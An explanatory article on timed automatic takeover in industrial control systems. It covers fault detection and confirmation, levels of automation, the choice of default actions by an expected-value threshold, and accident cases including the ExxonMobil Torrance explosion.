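# Automated repair and timed takeover in industrial control systems

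## What a timed takeover is

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, controllers, software and operator screens used to run a physical process. Refineries, power stations, waterworks and fuel terminals all run on such systems, which engineers also call operational technology. Some of these systems can carry out a timed takeover, in which the system detects a fault, alerts an operator and waits for a preset time, called the time limit. If no one answers within that time, the system acts on its own. This default action may be to stop the process, switch to spare equipment, send a robot or start a recovery plan.

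A timed takeover is useful because people have moved away from the machinery. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* describes how the operator who once opened and closed valves by hand became a supervisor in a control room. It cites a 2002 British survey in which 81% of 107 large industrial sites in England already had remote automated process control. The Ministry collected 325 French accidents, up to the end of 2012, in which the automation or its human supervision failed, or in which automation that could have helped was missing. Among the direct causes, operators' monitoring errors outnumbered component failures. An accident database leaves out faults that somebody caught in time, so these figures cannot show how reliable supervisors are. They are enough to establish that a plant that relies on a person at a screen needs a fallback for when that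 person does not act.

### The layers of a plant

Sensors measure level, pressure, temperature or flow. A controller, usually a small industrial computer, compares each reading with a target and moves a valve or changes a pump's speed to close the gap. It does this continuously, without human involvement. The operator screen shows readings from many controllers, often from several sites, and lets a person send commands back. When a reading passes a set limit, the system raises an alarm to prompt a person to act.

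The safety instrumented system is separate from all this and has its own sensors, logic and valves. When the process crosses a set limit, the system brings the plant to a safe state, in which the hazard is absent or contained, without waiting for human approval. Engineers call this a trip.

The French Ministry of Ecology describes an ammonia leak in August 1997 that shows why the layers need to be separate. An electrical malfunction wrongly relayed a compressor's shutoff signal, which closed the valve that drained liquid ammonia from a scrubber, a vessel for removing unwanted gases. The scrubber filled up, and neither layer caught the error because the local control system had no alarm and the safety system depended on the process control system. Liquid ammonia escaped and poisoned field operators. The smell alerted the control room operator. The plant later installed a central level control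 with an alarm, and a safety mechanism independent of the process controller.

Dangerous malfunctions usually begin in the hardware closest to the process, for example with a valve that will not close. The Ministry quotes a 2009 trade-magazine estimate that sensors and actuators (the devices that move valves and other machinery) account for about 90% of dangerous malfunctions, and computing hardware for less than 10%.

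### One fault at an unstaffed tank

In an invented example, a fuel terminal has no staff on site, and an operator in a distant control room watches it and several others. A delivery is filling a tank at the terminal. When the level reaches its target, the controller sends the inlet valve a command to close, but the valve has stuck open and the level keeps rising by 2 cm a minute. An alarm is set 1 m below the point of overflow, and the system or the operator can remotely close a backup valve upstream of the stuck one.

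From the alarm to the overflow there are 100 cm to fill at 2 cm a minute, which gives 50 minutes. (Those minutes belong to what engineers call the process safety time, the time from a failure to the harmful event if nothing is done.) Suppose, purely for illustration, that the designers have set a time limit of 20 minutes. The sequence then runs as follows:

1. The level sensor's reading crosses the alarm limit. The alarm appears on the operator's screen, and the timer starts.
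2. The operator can close the backup valve, send a technician or veto the pending automatic action, that is, order the system to leave the valve alone.
3. If no answer comes, the system passes the alarm to further people, such as a shift supervisor. This step is escalation.
4. At 20 minutes the level has risen by 40 cm. Still nobody has answered. The system closes the backup valve, and the level stops 60 cm short of overflow.
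5. The system reports what it has done, and the backup valve stays shut until a person takes control again.

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, divides fault management into detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation. The system at the tank handled all of these except diagnosis. It detected a high level, could calculate the time to overflow with a single division, and compensated by closing a valve. The same readings could have come from a stuck valve, a second delivery pumped in by mistake or a sensor drifting upwards, and the system did not identify the cause. The operator was needed for that diagnosis, but a timed takeover goes ahead without it.

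### Trips, takeovers and approvals

Two other arrangements are easily confused with a timed takeover. One is the safety trip. Suppose the invented tank also has a safety instrumented system with its own shutoff valve and its own level switch, 20 cm below the overflow. If the takeover fails, the level reaches that switch 40 minutes after the alarm, and the shutoff valve closes at once, even if the operator is at the screen and has a better plan. A trip has no waiting period because its designers set it to act when little time is left.

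The other is an approval system. It detects the same high level and may propose the same action, closing the backup valve, but it does not act until a person agrees. If nobody does, the fuel overflows at minute 50 with the proposal still awaiting approval (leaving aside the trip). This arrangement is sensible for an action that can wait until morning, such as restarting the delivery after a repair, but it does not protect an unstaffed site at night when the flow must be stopped.

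A timed takeover waits for a time limit to expire, then takes a default action. Waiting is safe only where the process is slow, as many industrial processes are. According to a National Academies Press volume on supervisory control, in power generation or chemical and oil production, many minutes or hours may pass after a control action before most of the response is complete. The default action may also take a long time to work, so the time limit has to expire well before the harm is due.

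A timed takeover is a form of traded control, a term used in research on cars and aircraft. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) explains that a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. Control can change hands, for example, because the person presses a button, the task enters a new phase, or the automation overrides the person when time is short. Automatic emergency braking in a car works in this last way and is the counterpart of a safety trip. But a timed takeover happens because there is a fault and an interval has passed in which nobody did anything. Timers on ships' bridges and in train cabs work on the same principle.

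### The ten-level scale

Engineers often place such arrangements on a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. The version in general use comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who set it out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer does everything. The table quotes the paper for levels 5 to 7 and paraphrases it for the others. The right-hand column applies each level to the backup valve at the invented tank, assuming the operator never responds and leaving out the safety trip.

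| Level | What the computer does | Result at the tank if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | Valve closes at once |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it is programmed to judge that necessary | Valve closes at once |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Valve closes at once |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | Valve closes at once, and a report follows |
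| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Valve closes when the time runs out |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Valve stays open, tank overflows |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Tank overflows |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few actions | Tank overflows |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | Tank overflows |
| 1 | Offers no help | Tank overflows |

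Only level 6 sets a time limit for the human to respond. At level 5 the system never acts without an answer, and at level 7 it acts first. The FAA restates the scale in plainer words and agrees on all three points. Summaries on the web sometimes wrongly describe levels 5 and 7 as acting when the human fails to respond. A terminal owner who trusted such a summary could buy a level 5 system believing it would close the valve overnight.

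Level 5 corresponds to management by consent, in which the system acts only after a person approves, and level 6 to management by exception, in which it acts unless a person objects. The two differ only in what the system does when it gets no answer. If the operator has fallen asleep, the system does not act under management by consent but does under management by exception. Researchers have run experiments to test whether an alert operator notices a countdown and stops a wrong action in time.

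A timed takeover fits roughly at level 6. The scale includes only one human response, the veto, but real operators have others. The most common is acknowledgement, a click that signals that somebody has seen the alarm. It does not show that the person understands the fault or is correcting it. If acknowledgement stops the timer, a sleepy operator can remove the tank's protection with one tap on a phone, but if the timer keeps running, the system may close the valve while the operator is in the middle of a better remedy. Level 6 does not define which should happen, so a specification has to.

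For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. This seems to count against timed takeover, since an overflowing fuel tank is certainly a risk. But the advice makes most sense where somebody is present to act on the suggestion. At an unstaffed terminal, nobody would read it and the fuel would keep flowing. The concern about uncertainty still applies there, and it is a reason to choose default actions whose results engineers can predict, such as closing one valve, over elaborate recoveries that depend on the right diagnosis.

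Some researchers would drop the scale. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning report from their work in the process industries that plants combine so many protections, controllers, scripts and routines that giving a configuration one level is speculative. They add that several airlines began with rigid levels for cockpit automation and gave them up after using them in training and operation. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger said that a drilling-automation group had reviewed such scales over five or six meetings. The architect asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

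The tank example supports Jamieson and Skraaning's objection, because no single number on the scale describes the whole terminal. The ordinary level controller runs without operator involvement, the trip acts and then reports, the takeover allows a veto, and a restart might need approval. The objection is weaker against a narrower use of the scale, in which a reviewer considers one action at a time and asks what happens to it if the operator does nothing. Jamieson and Skraaning mainly dispute the claim that levels of automation predict how well people will perform, which the narrower use does not make.

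### What silence can mean

When the 20 minutes at the tank run out, the system's only information about the operator is that no command has arrived. This can happen in several quite different situations.

An operator who has read the alarm, agrees that closing the backup valve is right and lets the timer run is using management by exception as its designers intended. The operator may also fail to respond because they are asleep, ill or on the way to another site, or because they are present but overloaded. More than half of the accidents in the French Ministry of Ecology sample arose outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or restarts, when an operator is likely to be busy with other tasks.

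Silence may mean that the link has broken, so that the alarm never reached the control room or the operator's veto never reached the terminal. Or the alarm may have arrived and nobody saw it, perhaps because somebody had silenced it weeks before. The FAA warns that people tend to ignore, mistrust or turn off an alarm that is probably false. A technician may also be driving to the terminal to shut the valve by hand, without having notified the system. If the system acts then, it makes a spurious takeover, which is an automatic action taken when there is no fault or when a person is already dealing with one.

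Even an operator who is at the screen and paying attention can mistakenly leave an alarm unanswered. The French Ministry of Ecology sorts monitoring errors into perception, interpretation, decision-making and execution. In the tank example, the operator could miss the alarm, mistake it for a bad sensor, understand it but wrongly decide there is time to finish another job, or send the right command to the wrong tank. The timer registers all four as no response.

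An acknowledgement shows that the alarm got through and that somebody was there to press the button. It does not show whether the operator agreed or was overloaded, or whether they read the alarm correctly.

So a designer cannot defend a timed takeover by saying that the operator consented, because silence may mean other things and the system cannot tell which. The default action has to be acceptable in those other cases too. Closing the backup valve mostly meets that standard. An absent operator would have wanted it closed, an overloaded operator has one less task, and a technician who is already on the way makes an unnecessary trip. A broken link is a harder case. If the timer runs on a computer in the distant control room, the failure that blocked the alarm or the veto can also block the command to close the valve. The timer and the logic that closes the valve therefore need to be at the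 terminal.

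## Detecting a fault and confirming that it is real

An operator who answers an alarm can check it against other readings and decide that it makes no sense. In a timed takeover, there might be no one to do that, so the system has to check its own evidence before it acts.

### Limits and timers

The simplest detector is a fixed limit, such as the alarm 1 m below overflow at the invented tank. Engineers usually set the alarm to clear at a slightly lower value than the limit, so that a reading hovering there does not repeatedly switch it on and off. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) uses this design for all 22 alarms of a simulated chemical plant.

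A fixed-limit alarm misses any fault that keeps the reading inside the permitted range. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) added artificial disturbances in four grades of severity to recorded data from a sodium test loop with 143 measurement channels. Limit alarms on this data raised no false alarms, but their median detection rate was zero in the three milder grades and about 11% in the most severe.

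Timers can catch some faults much earlier. Instrumentation Tools, an engineering website, gives the example of a dam gate that takes a known time to open fully. If it takes much longer, something has probably jammed, and if it finishes too soon, it may already have been partway open. A related check raises an alarm when a value that should vary stays constant for too long, which may mean a sensor is stuck. Plausibility checks reject physically impossible readings, such as a tank level that jumps a metre in one second.

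Suppose a tank's inlet valve normally closes in 30 seconds and has a switch that confirms the closed position. If the valve stuck, a step timer would raise an alarm 30 seconds after the command to close, before the tank level rose enough to trigger its own alarm, and would point to the valve as the cause. But a timer covers only the movements that someone thought to time, and a broken position switch produces the same alarm as a stuck valve.

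### Comparing readings with a model

A more general method is to predict what a sensor should read and subtract the prediction from the measurement. The difference is called a residual. If the tank has a cross-section of 100 m² (again invented), an inflow of 2 m³ a minute should raise the level by 2 cm a minute. If the level rises at that rate while the inlet flow meter reads zero, the residual is 2 cm a minute, and either an instrument is wrong or fuel is entering by another route.

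The stuck valve produces no residual in this calculation because the level and the flow agree. It shows up only if the model also includes the command to close and therefore predicts a flow of zero. So a residual reveals only the faults that break a relationship the engineers included in the model. They also have to allow a tolerance for errors in the model, and faults smaller than the tolerance go undetected.

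A large plant has too many relationships between measurements for anyone to write them all down, so engineers estimate them from data. Setting a separate limit on each sensor works poorly in such a plant because false alarms add up. If a healthy sensor's readings follow a normal distribution, limits three standard deviations either side of the mean give a false alarm on about 0.27% of readings. With 53 independent sensors, at least one would be outside its limits in about 13% of samples from a healthy plant.

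Principal component analysis (PCA) treats the readings together. It finds the main patterns in which they rise and fall during normal operation, and two statistics then summarise each new set of readings:

- T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ, where tᵢ is the position along pattern i and λᵢ is the normal variance along it. A high value means the plant has moved unusually far in a familiar direction.
- Q = Σ (zⱼ − ẑⱼ)², where zⱼ is the scaled reading of sensor j and ẑⱼ is the value that the patterns would give it. A high value means the readings no longer fit together.

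Vyas and Mercangöz fed 34 measurements and eight controller outputs into such a monitor, and confirmed a fault when either statistic exceeded its limit for three consecutive samples, taken every half minute. Confirmation took 2.0 minutes for a failed pump, 1.5 minutes for a loss of cooling and 1.0 minute for a biased pressure sensor. A gas valve that gradually lost capacity took 8.5 minutes, because the pressure had to drift considerably first.

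Learned detectors use a neural network or another trained model to make the prediction. An autoencoder, for example, compresses the readings and rebuilds them, and a large difference between the original and rebuilt readings is treated as a sign of a fault. Such models can capture curved relationships and sequences that PCA misses, but the training data alone determines what they treat as normal. If the plant later switches to another product or throughput, healthy operation can look like a fault. Adding every operating condition to the training data widens the range treated as normal, so the detector can miss moderate faults. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, warns that models may lose accuracy when production changes, and that alarm errors could cause needless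 downtime or safety incidents.

### Scores on simulated and real plants

The standard test is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant published in 1993, with about 50 variables and 20 faults. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on it. The ensemble uses linear regression to predict each sensor's reading from all the others, and the LSTM is a neural network that works on sequences. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the faults.

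| Fault | Fixed limits (±3 standard deviations) | PCA | Autoencoder | Ensemble | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feed composition | 86.8 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| 5: condenser cooling water | 41.0 | 16.4 | 65.7 | 99.7 | 28.6 |
| 10: feed temperature | 49.3 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 20.7 |
| 14: sticking cooling valve | 87.1 | 79.1 | 85.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| 19: undisclosed | 42.3 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 69.4 | 22.8 |

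The ensemble did best on most faults, though it scored below 80% on five of the 17 in the full table. Fixed limits beat PCA, the autoencoder and the LSTM on faults 10 and 19. Part of that lead may arise because fixed limits raise alarms more often, whether or not there is a fault. Accuracy can't show whether this is the case, because it combines correct alarms during faults with the correct absence of alarms at other times.

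The comparison leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15, which researchers widely regard as undetectable. Fault 15 is a sticking valve, like fault 14, so detecting one sticking valve does not guarantee detecting another. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) includes all three faults in its test of a network that learns connections between sensors. The chance that the network gave a faulty stretch of data a higher anomaly score than a healthy one averaged 0.77, where 0.5 is guesswork. On fault 4, a change in cooling-water temperature, it was only 0.515, although the ensemble had reached 99.7% accuracy on the same fault. The two measures are not directly comparable, but each result alone would give a buyer a very different impression of how hard that fault is to detect.

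Ammar Khodja and colleagues cite two earlier graph-based methods that found about 83% and 85% of faulty samples at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports a best F1 score of 0.896, which combines the share of faulty samples detected with the share of alarms that are real. The second share depends heavily on how common faults are in the test, and in each of that paper's test runs the fault is present in the last 800 of 960 samples. A real plant is healthy nearly all the time, so a much smaller share of the same detector's alarms would be real.

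Blakely fixed the false-alarm rate in advance and calculated how many false alarms it would produce each day. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29. At the 0.1% setting, the best neural detector flagged all the readings affected by a drifting, intermittent sensor on the Tennessee Eastman simulator, but only 10% of them on the sodium loop. The best classical detector, from a group that included PCA, flagged all of them on both. On one other disturbance, however, its detection rate fell from 100% on the simulator to 6% on the loop. The two plants differ in many ways besides one being simulated, so the experiment cannot show what caused the drops.

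Blakely reports that when Hartung and colleagues benchmarked thirty methods, average scores on two real pilot plants were far below those usually published for the simulator. *NoBOOM*, a collection of real chemical-plant data that includes a running process at BASF, makes the same criticism of simulated data. A terminal owner should therefore treat a benchmark score as a reason to run a trial at the terminal, and ask for the false-alarm rate and detection delay measured there.

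### A bad sensor or a bad process

A process fault usually disturbs several readings in a way that makes physical sense. A sensor fault changes one reading and leaves the related ones behind. At the tank, the inlet flow meter helps to tell them apart:

| Level reading | Inlet flow meter | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rising 2 cm a minute | Matching flow | Fuel really is coming in |
| Rising 2 cm a minute | No flow | Level sensor drifting, or fuel entering elsewhere |
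| Steady | Flow continuing | Level sensor frozen, flow meter wrong, or a leak |

The last row is the dangerous one, since the tank may be filling while the level alarm stays silent.

These differences are clearest early on. Vyas and Mercangöz made a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low, and Q rose first because the false reading was inconsistent with the others. The controller used the same sensor and responded to the false reading, so T² rose later as the plant itself moved away from normal. Without intervention, this sensor fault shut down the simulated plant after about three hours.

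The rule-based diagnosis listed a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, and language models did somewhat better. Many errors involved faults with similar early symptoms but different remedies, such as a restricted gas vent and a biased pressure sensor. The simulated safety interlocks avoided this problem because they used the plant's true state, but a real safety instrumented system has to rely on its own sensors.

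### Two-out-of-three voting

If two level sensors disagree, the system cannot determine which is wrong. With three, it can use a vote and act when at least two readings cross the limit, so one faulty sensor can neither cause an action nor prevent one.

As an invented example, suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real high level, and that the sensors fail independently. For either type of error, the chance that at least two sensors make it at the same time is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the chance for one sensor. With p at 1%, this is about 0.03%.

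| Arrangement | False alarm | Missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trigger | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The two-sensor arrangements reduce one kind of error but roughly double the other, while voting among three sensors reduces both. Voting also helps with maintenance, because a reading that keeps differing from the other two identifies the sensor to repair. While that sensor is out of service, the designer has to choose whether either remaining sensor can trigger the action alone or both must agree.

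These checks depend on the sensors being independent. Three sensors of the same make, calibrated by the same technician with the same wrong reference, can all give the same wrong level. So can three sensors that share a power supply or a blocked connection to the tank. The control and safety systems in the French ammonia leak also lacked independence.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. In an invented example, a detector checks a piece of equipment every hour, or 8,760 times a year. The equipment has one real fault a year, and the detector catches 99% of real faults and raises one false alarm per 1,000 checks. That gives an average of 0.99 real alarms and about 8.76 false ones a year, so only about 10% of alarms are real.

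Now require a second detector, equally good, to agree before the system acts. If its errors are fully independent, it repeats only one in 1,000 of the first detector's false alarms. If 5% of the false alarms have a cause that affects both detectors, the result is much worse:

| Arrangement | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 0.99 | 8.76 | 10% |
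| Two, fully independent | 0.98 | 0.009 | 99% |
| Two, with 5% of false alarms shared | 0.98 | 0.45 | 69% |

The shared causes account for nearly all the remaining false alarms. To make 90% of alarms real, the designers would have to cut the overlap from 5% to about 1%. Adding a third detector exposed to the same causes would barely help. Requiring both detectors to agree also raises the share of real faults missed from 1% to about 2%.

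Checking more often also produces more false alarms. At one check a minute with the same error rate per check, the single detector would raise about 526 false alarms a year, and only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real. Many of the false alarms might be one long disturbance counted repeatedly, but an error rate that sounds small per check can still make a detector useless to a control room.

### How much confirmation is enough

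The easiest way to confirm a fault is to wait for the same detector to flag it again. Vyas and Mercangöz set their limits so that about 1% of normal samples would exceed them, or about 29 crossings a day for each statistic at their sampling rate. If the samples were independent, three crossings in a row would happen by chance about once a year. Real samples are not independent, because hot weather or a drifting sensor affects many consecutive readings. Repetition therefore filters out brief noise, but it cannot serve as the second detector in the calculation above.

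The detector used to confirm a fault should use different hardware from the one that first reported it and, preferably, measure a different quantity. Blakely found that a detector based on how fast readings change scored a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, while detectors that compared levels identified it easily. For a tank with a radar level gauge, a float switch on its own wiring is better confirmation than a second radar gauge of the same model. A flow meter is also useful because its errors are largely independent of those of the gauge and the switch.

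Acting without human review therefore requires agreement between at least two detectors that do not share a sensor, power supply or network link, and an estimate of how often something could still cause false alarms in both. The required percentage of alarms that are real depends on the consequences of a wrong action. For closing a backup valve that a person can easily reopen, 69% may be enough, but for an action that is expensive or hard to reverse, even 99% may not be. At the single detector's 10%, there would be almost nine needless takeovers a year if nobody intervened.

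Confirmation also takes time. At the tank, waiting for three samples half a minute apart lets the level rise by 2 or 3 cm. A delay of 8.5 minutes, as with the gradually failing gas valve, would use up 17 cm of the 100 cm available. The system can alert the operator at the first detection and collect further evidence while the timer runs, so confirmation adds no delay if it finishes within the 20 minutes. A second detector that checks only once an hour would be useless here because the tank can overflow between checks.

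## Choosing what the system may do when nobody answers

The more harm an action could do on a false alarm, the stronger the evidence of a fault must be before the system takes it. Closing the tank's backup valve on a false alarm makes a delivery late, while forcing an inlet valve that was never stuck may break the valve. Designers therefore have to choose the default action and the evidence required for it together.

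### Six default actions

Default actions range from doing nothing to attempting a repair. The table applies six of them to the invented tank.

| Default action | At the tank | Can a person undo it? | If the system acts late | If there was no fault | Danger to people on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | Go on calling people | Not after an overflow | Waiting is itself the delay | No cost | Spilled fuel, possibly fire |
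| Hold the present state | Lock valves and pumps as they are | Yes, until the overflow | No difference, as the tank fills anyway | Controls frozen for no reason | Spilled fuel, possibly fire |
| Reduce load | Slow the delivery pump | Yes | It gains less time | Slower delivery | Low |
| Stop | Close the backup valve | Yes | Overflow at minute 50 | Interrupted delivery | A pressure surge in the pipe |
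| Switch to spare equipment | Divert the fuel to a second tank | Not if two fuels mix | Overflow at minute 50 | Fuel in the wrong tank | Anyone working on the second tank |
| Attempt a repair | Drive the stuck valve back and forth | Not if the valve breaks | Little harm, if the backup valve is shut | A damaged valve | Anyone working at the valve |

Waiting for an operator to respond can be the most harmful choice. The French Ministry of Ecology describes a sodium tank that overflowed in February 1999 because the operator who was supposed to listen for the level alarm was busy in another unit. The sodium exploded when it touched snow outside. Afterwards the plant connected the transfer system to the alarms.

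Holding the controls in their present state works only if the process also stops changing. At a French biogas plant in March 2010, a bad connection on one valve locked up the automatic controls, so the plant could neither transfer the gas nor burn it off. Gas production continued, and 600 kg escaped through a safety valve. Reducing load at least gives more time to respond. If the system halved the flow into the tank at minute 20, the remaining 30 minutes would become 60.

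Reversing a command may not undo its effects. For example, a person can reopen a valve but cannot unmix two fuels. In January 2009, a valve that had not closed properly let petrol into heating oil from a French refinery, and about 2,600 m³ of the mixture reached more than 2,000 customers.

A technician responding to the alarm may be at a normally unstaffed site when the system acts. Closing a distant valve is unlikely to hurt the technician, but starting a pump or moving a valve they are working on could. The system therefore needs a reliable way to detect that somebody has arrived, or a local switch that blocks such actions.

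### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the fault is real, D the harm avoided by acting now on a real fault, and F the harm done by acting when there is no fault. On average, acting gains pD − (1 − p)F. This is positive when

p > F / (F + D)

so the system should act on silence when p exceeds that threshold.

Two invented cases show how much the threshold can vary. In the first, the system closes the tank's backup valve. A needless closure costs $20,000 in delayed deliveries and an overflow costs $2 million, so the threshold is 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1%. In the second, the backup valve is already shut, and the system could try to free the inlet valve by driving it back and forth at full force, which nobody has tried before. Success would save $100,000 in lost deliveries, but doing this to a healthy valve could break it and cost $500,000. The threshold is 500,000 / 600,000,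 or about 83%.

The next table gives the average gain from acting at each of the three confidence levels from the earlier detector example: one detector, two detectors that share some causes of false alarms, and two fully independent detectors.

| Probability that the fault is real | Close the backup valve | Try the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$182,000 | −$440,000 |
| 69% | +$1,373,800 | −$86,000 |
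| 99% | +$1,979,800 | +$94,000 |

Closing the valve is worthwhile even when nine alarms in ten are false. But at that rate the single detector's needless closures would cost about $175,000 a year, and staff who kept having to reopen the valve might disable the takeover, so a second detector could still pay for itself.

D is easy to overstate because it is the difference between acting now and what would happen otherwise, which may include a late answer from the operator or a safety trip. If there is a 90% chance that a late answer or a trip would prevent the overflow anyway, D falls from $2 million to $200,000 and the threshold rises to about 9%, just below the single detector's 10%. Likewise, if the untried repair works only half the time, its average benefit falls to $50,000 and its threshold rises to about 91%, even if a failed attempt does no further damage.

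Researchers have used similar rules to divide work between people and machines. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed an expected-value test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test requires the rates of missed faults and false alarms for both the person and the machine, the prior probability of failure, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. A designer needs the same information to judge whether waiting longer for the operator is worthwhile.

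### When stopping creates a hazard

A stopped plant is in a safe state only if stopping has dealt with the hazard, so shutting down can leave people at risk as well as lose production.

The French Ministry of Ecology says it is quite common for an automated safety shutdown to turn a minor technical incident into a serious accident. It gives no rate, so this does not show that stopping is usually dangerous, but the individual cases show how it can be.

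One danger is that a chemical reaction can continue after its cooling stops. On the night of 14 July 2007, a thunderstorm knocked out one of the generators supplying a polystyrene plant. The remaining two could not carry the load, and at 10:46 pm the unit went into safety mode, which shut off all its utilities (the shared services a plant runs on). Pressure in the first reactor had begun to rise by 11:05. The operator had three production lines to make safe and opened the reactor's vent too late. At 11:20 a safety disc burst and released a mixture containing 10 tonnes of polystyrene and 3 tonnes of styrene. Because this safety mode needed a person to complete it, it is a poor default when nobody answers.

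Loss of power had a similar effect at another French chemical plant in October 2004. A fire cut the supply, the changeover to emergency power failed, and a reactor lost its cooling and stirring while the reaction inside was still producing heat. About 280 kg of ammonia escaped. A default action that cut the power to such a reactor would leave it in much the same condition.

Equipment that cleans or removes dangerous gases may also have to keep running. In July 2010, a fire in an electrical cabinet shut down a plant making sodium carbonate and bicarbonate. The plant's gas scrubber stopped suddenly, and between 2 and 8 kg of ammonia gas escaped. Stopping one unit can also disrupt others. In November 2002, a worker testing an idle boiler at a petrochemical site closed the fuel valve of the one in use by mistake. The loss of steam shut down the steam cracker, which breaks hydrocarbons into smaller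 molecules, and the site burned off 800 tonnes of hydrocarbons in its flare.

Even closing a valve can do damage if it happens too quickly. In September 2004, an automatic shutoff at a French glue factory closed the valves on a caustic soda line so fast that it caused water hammer, a pressure shock in the pipe. The line leaked 50 litres of soda, some of which reached a river. The tank's backup valve could cause the same shock, so it should close gradually. Closing it over two minutes would let the level rise by at most another 4 cm. Motor standards also distinguish between abrupt and gradual stops. A glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric lists one type of stop that cuts the motor's power at once and another that slows the motor under control before cutting the power.

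### Holding a plant in standby

A standby mode can have its own dangers, even if it seems to avoid those of a full shutdown. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes an example in detail in *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017).

On 16 February 2015, a machine in the refinery's catalytic cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into petrol, vibrated beyond its limit. The control system automatically put the unit into a standby mode that ExxonMobil called Safe Park. The system stopped the oil feed and closed the valves between the unit's hydrocarbon side and its air side. But hydrocarbons remained in a distillation column, and the electrostatic precipitator, a dust collector that makes sparks in normal use, stayed on.

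Two barriers were supposed to keep the hydrocarbons away from the air: a layer of catalyst powder resting on a closed valve, and steam pressure in the reactor. Six years of abrasion had worn the valve so badly that the powder leaked through it within minutes. Operators tried four times to restart a vibrating machine, then began isolating it so that workers could inspect the inside. On 18 February, steam was escaping from a joint that the workers needed to reach, so a supervisor ordered a reduction in the main steam flow. The flow fell from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour, which left too little pressure to hold back the hydrocarbons. They reached the dust collector and exploded. Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries suffered while running away.

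The CSB gives four reasons why ExxonMobil kept the unit in standby after staff knew that the valve was leaking. Restarting from standby was quicker, and the company believed that a full shutdown could be more dangerous. Nobody had analysed the risk of relying on steam alone, and no procedure required a shutdown when one barrier failed. The French accidents suggest that the company's fear of shutting down had some basis, but without an analysis of the risk of staying in standby, it could not compare the two risks.

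ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for operating in it. Staff relied on the valve's closed position and the steam flow, neither of which showed whether the barriers were working. The CSB suggests measuring the pressure difference between the reactor and the column directly, and shutting the unit down if the difference falls too low. It also recommended that ExxonMobil write a procedure for every operating mode of such units at its US refineries. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) records that the company took acceptable action. A designer who chooses standby as the default action therefore also needs to choose what the system does by default when standby stops being safe.

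### Where the rule breaks down

Engineers may not have the numbers that the threshold rule requires. This hardly matters for the backup valve, because they need only be confident that p is above about 1%. For the repair, they would have to tell a p of 80% from one of 90%, and they would have no record of earlier attempts from which to estimate the repair's benefit.

An error in F can be just as serious. Before the Torrance explosion, ExxonMobil reviewed what would happen if the catalyst valve wore out. According to the CSB, the review considered only normal operation and listed a financial consequence but no safety one. Using that figure in the rule would have greatly underestimated the harm of relying on the valve in standby.

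The harm may also fall on people who had no part in the decision. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery* reports that the accident raised petrol prices and cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion. An owner who counts only its own losses would leave that out. But even a count of everyone's losses could favour putting one technician at risk to save the owner a large amount of money.

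Irreversible losses are another difficulty for expected value. A 1% chance of losing $100 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 million, but losing $100 million might bankrupt a company that could easily survive losing $1 million, and no payment can reverse a death. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and one common alternative in decision theory is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. At the tank, this still favours closing the backup valve, because closing it risks $20,000 and not closing it risks $2 million. It rules out the untried repair even at 99% confidence, because the repair could lose $500,000 and leaving the valve alone loses at most $100,000. This criterion is too cautious for everyday decisions, but it makes sense where the worst outcome is a death or the loss of the plant.

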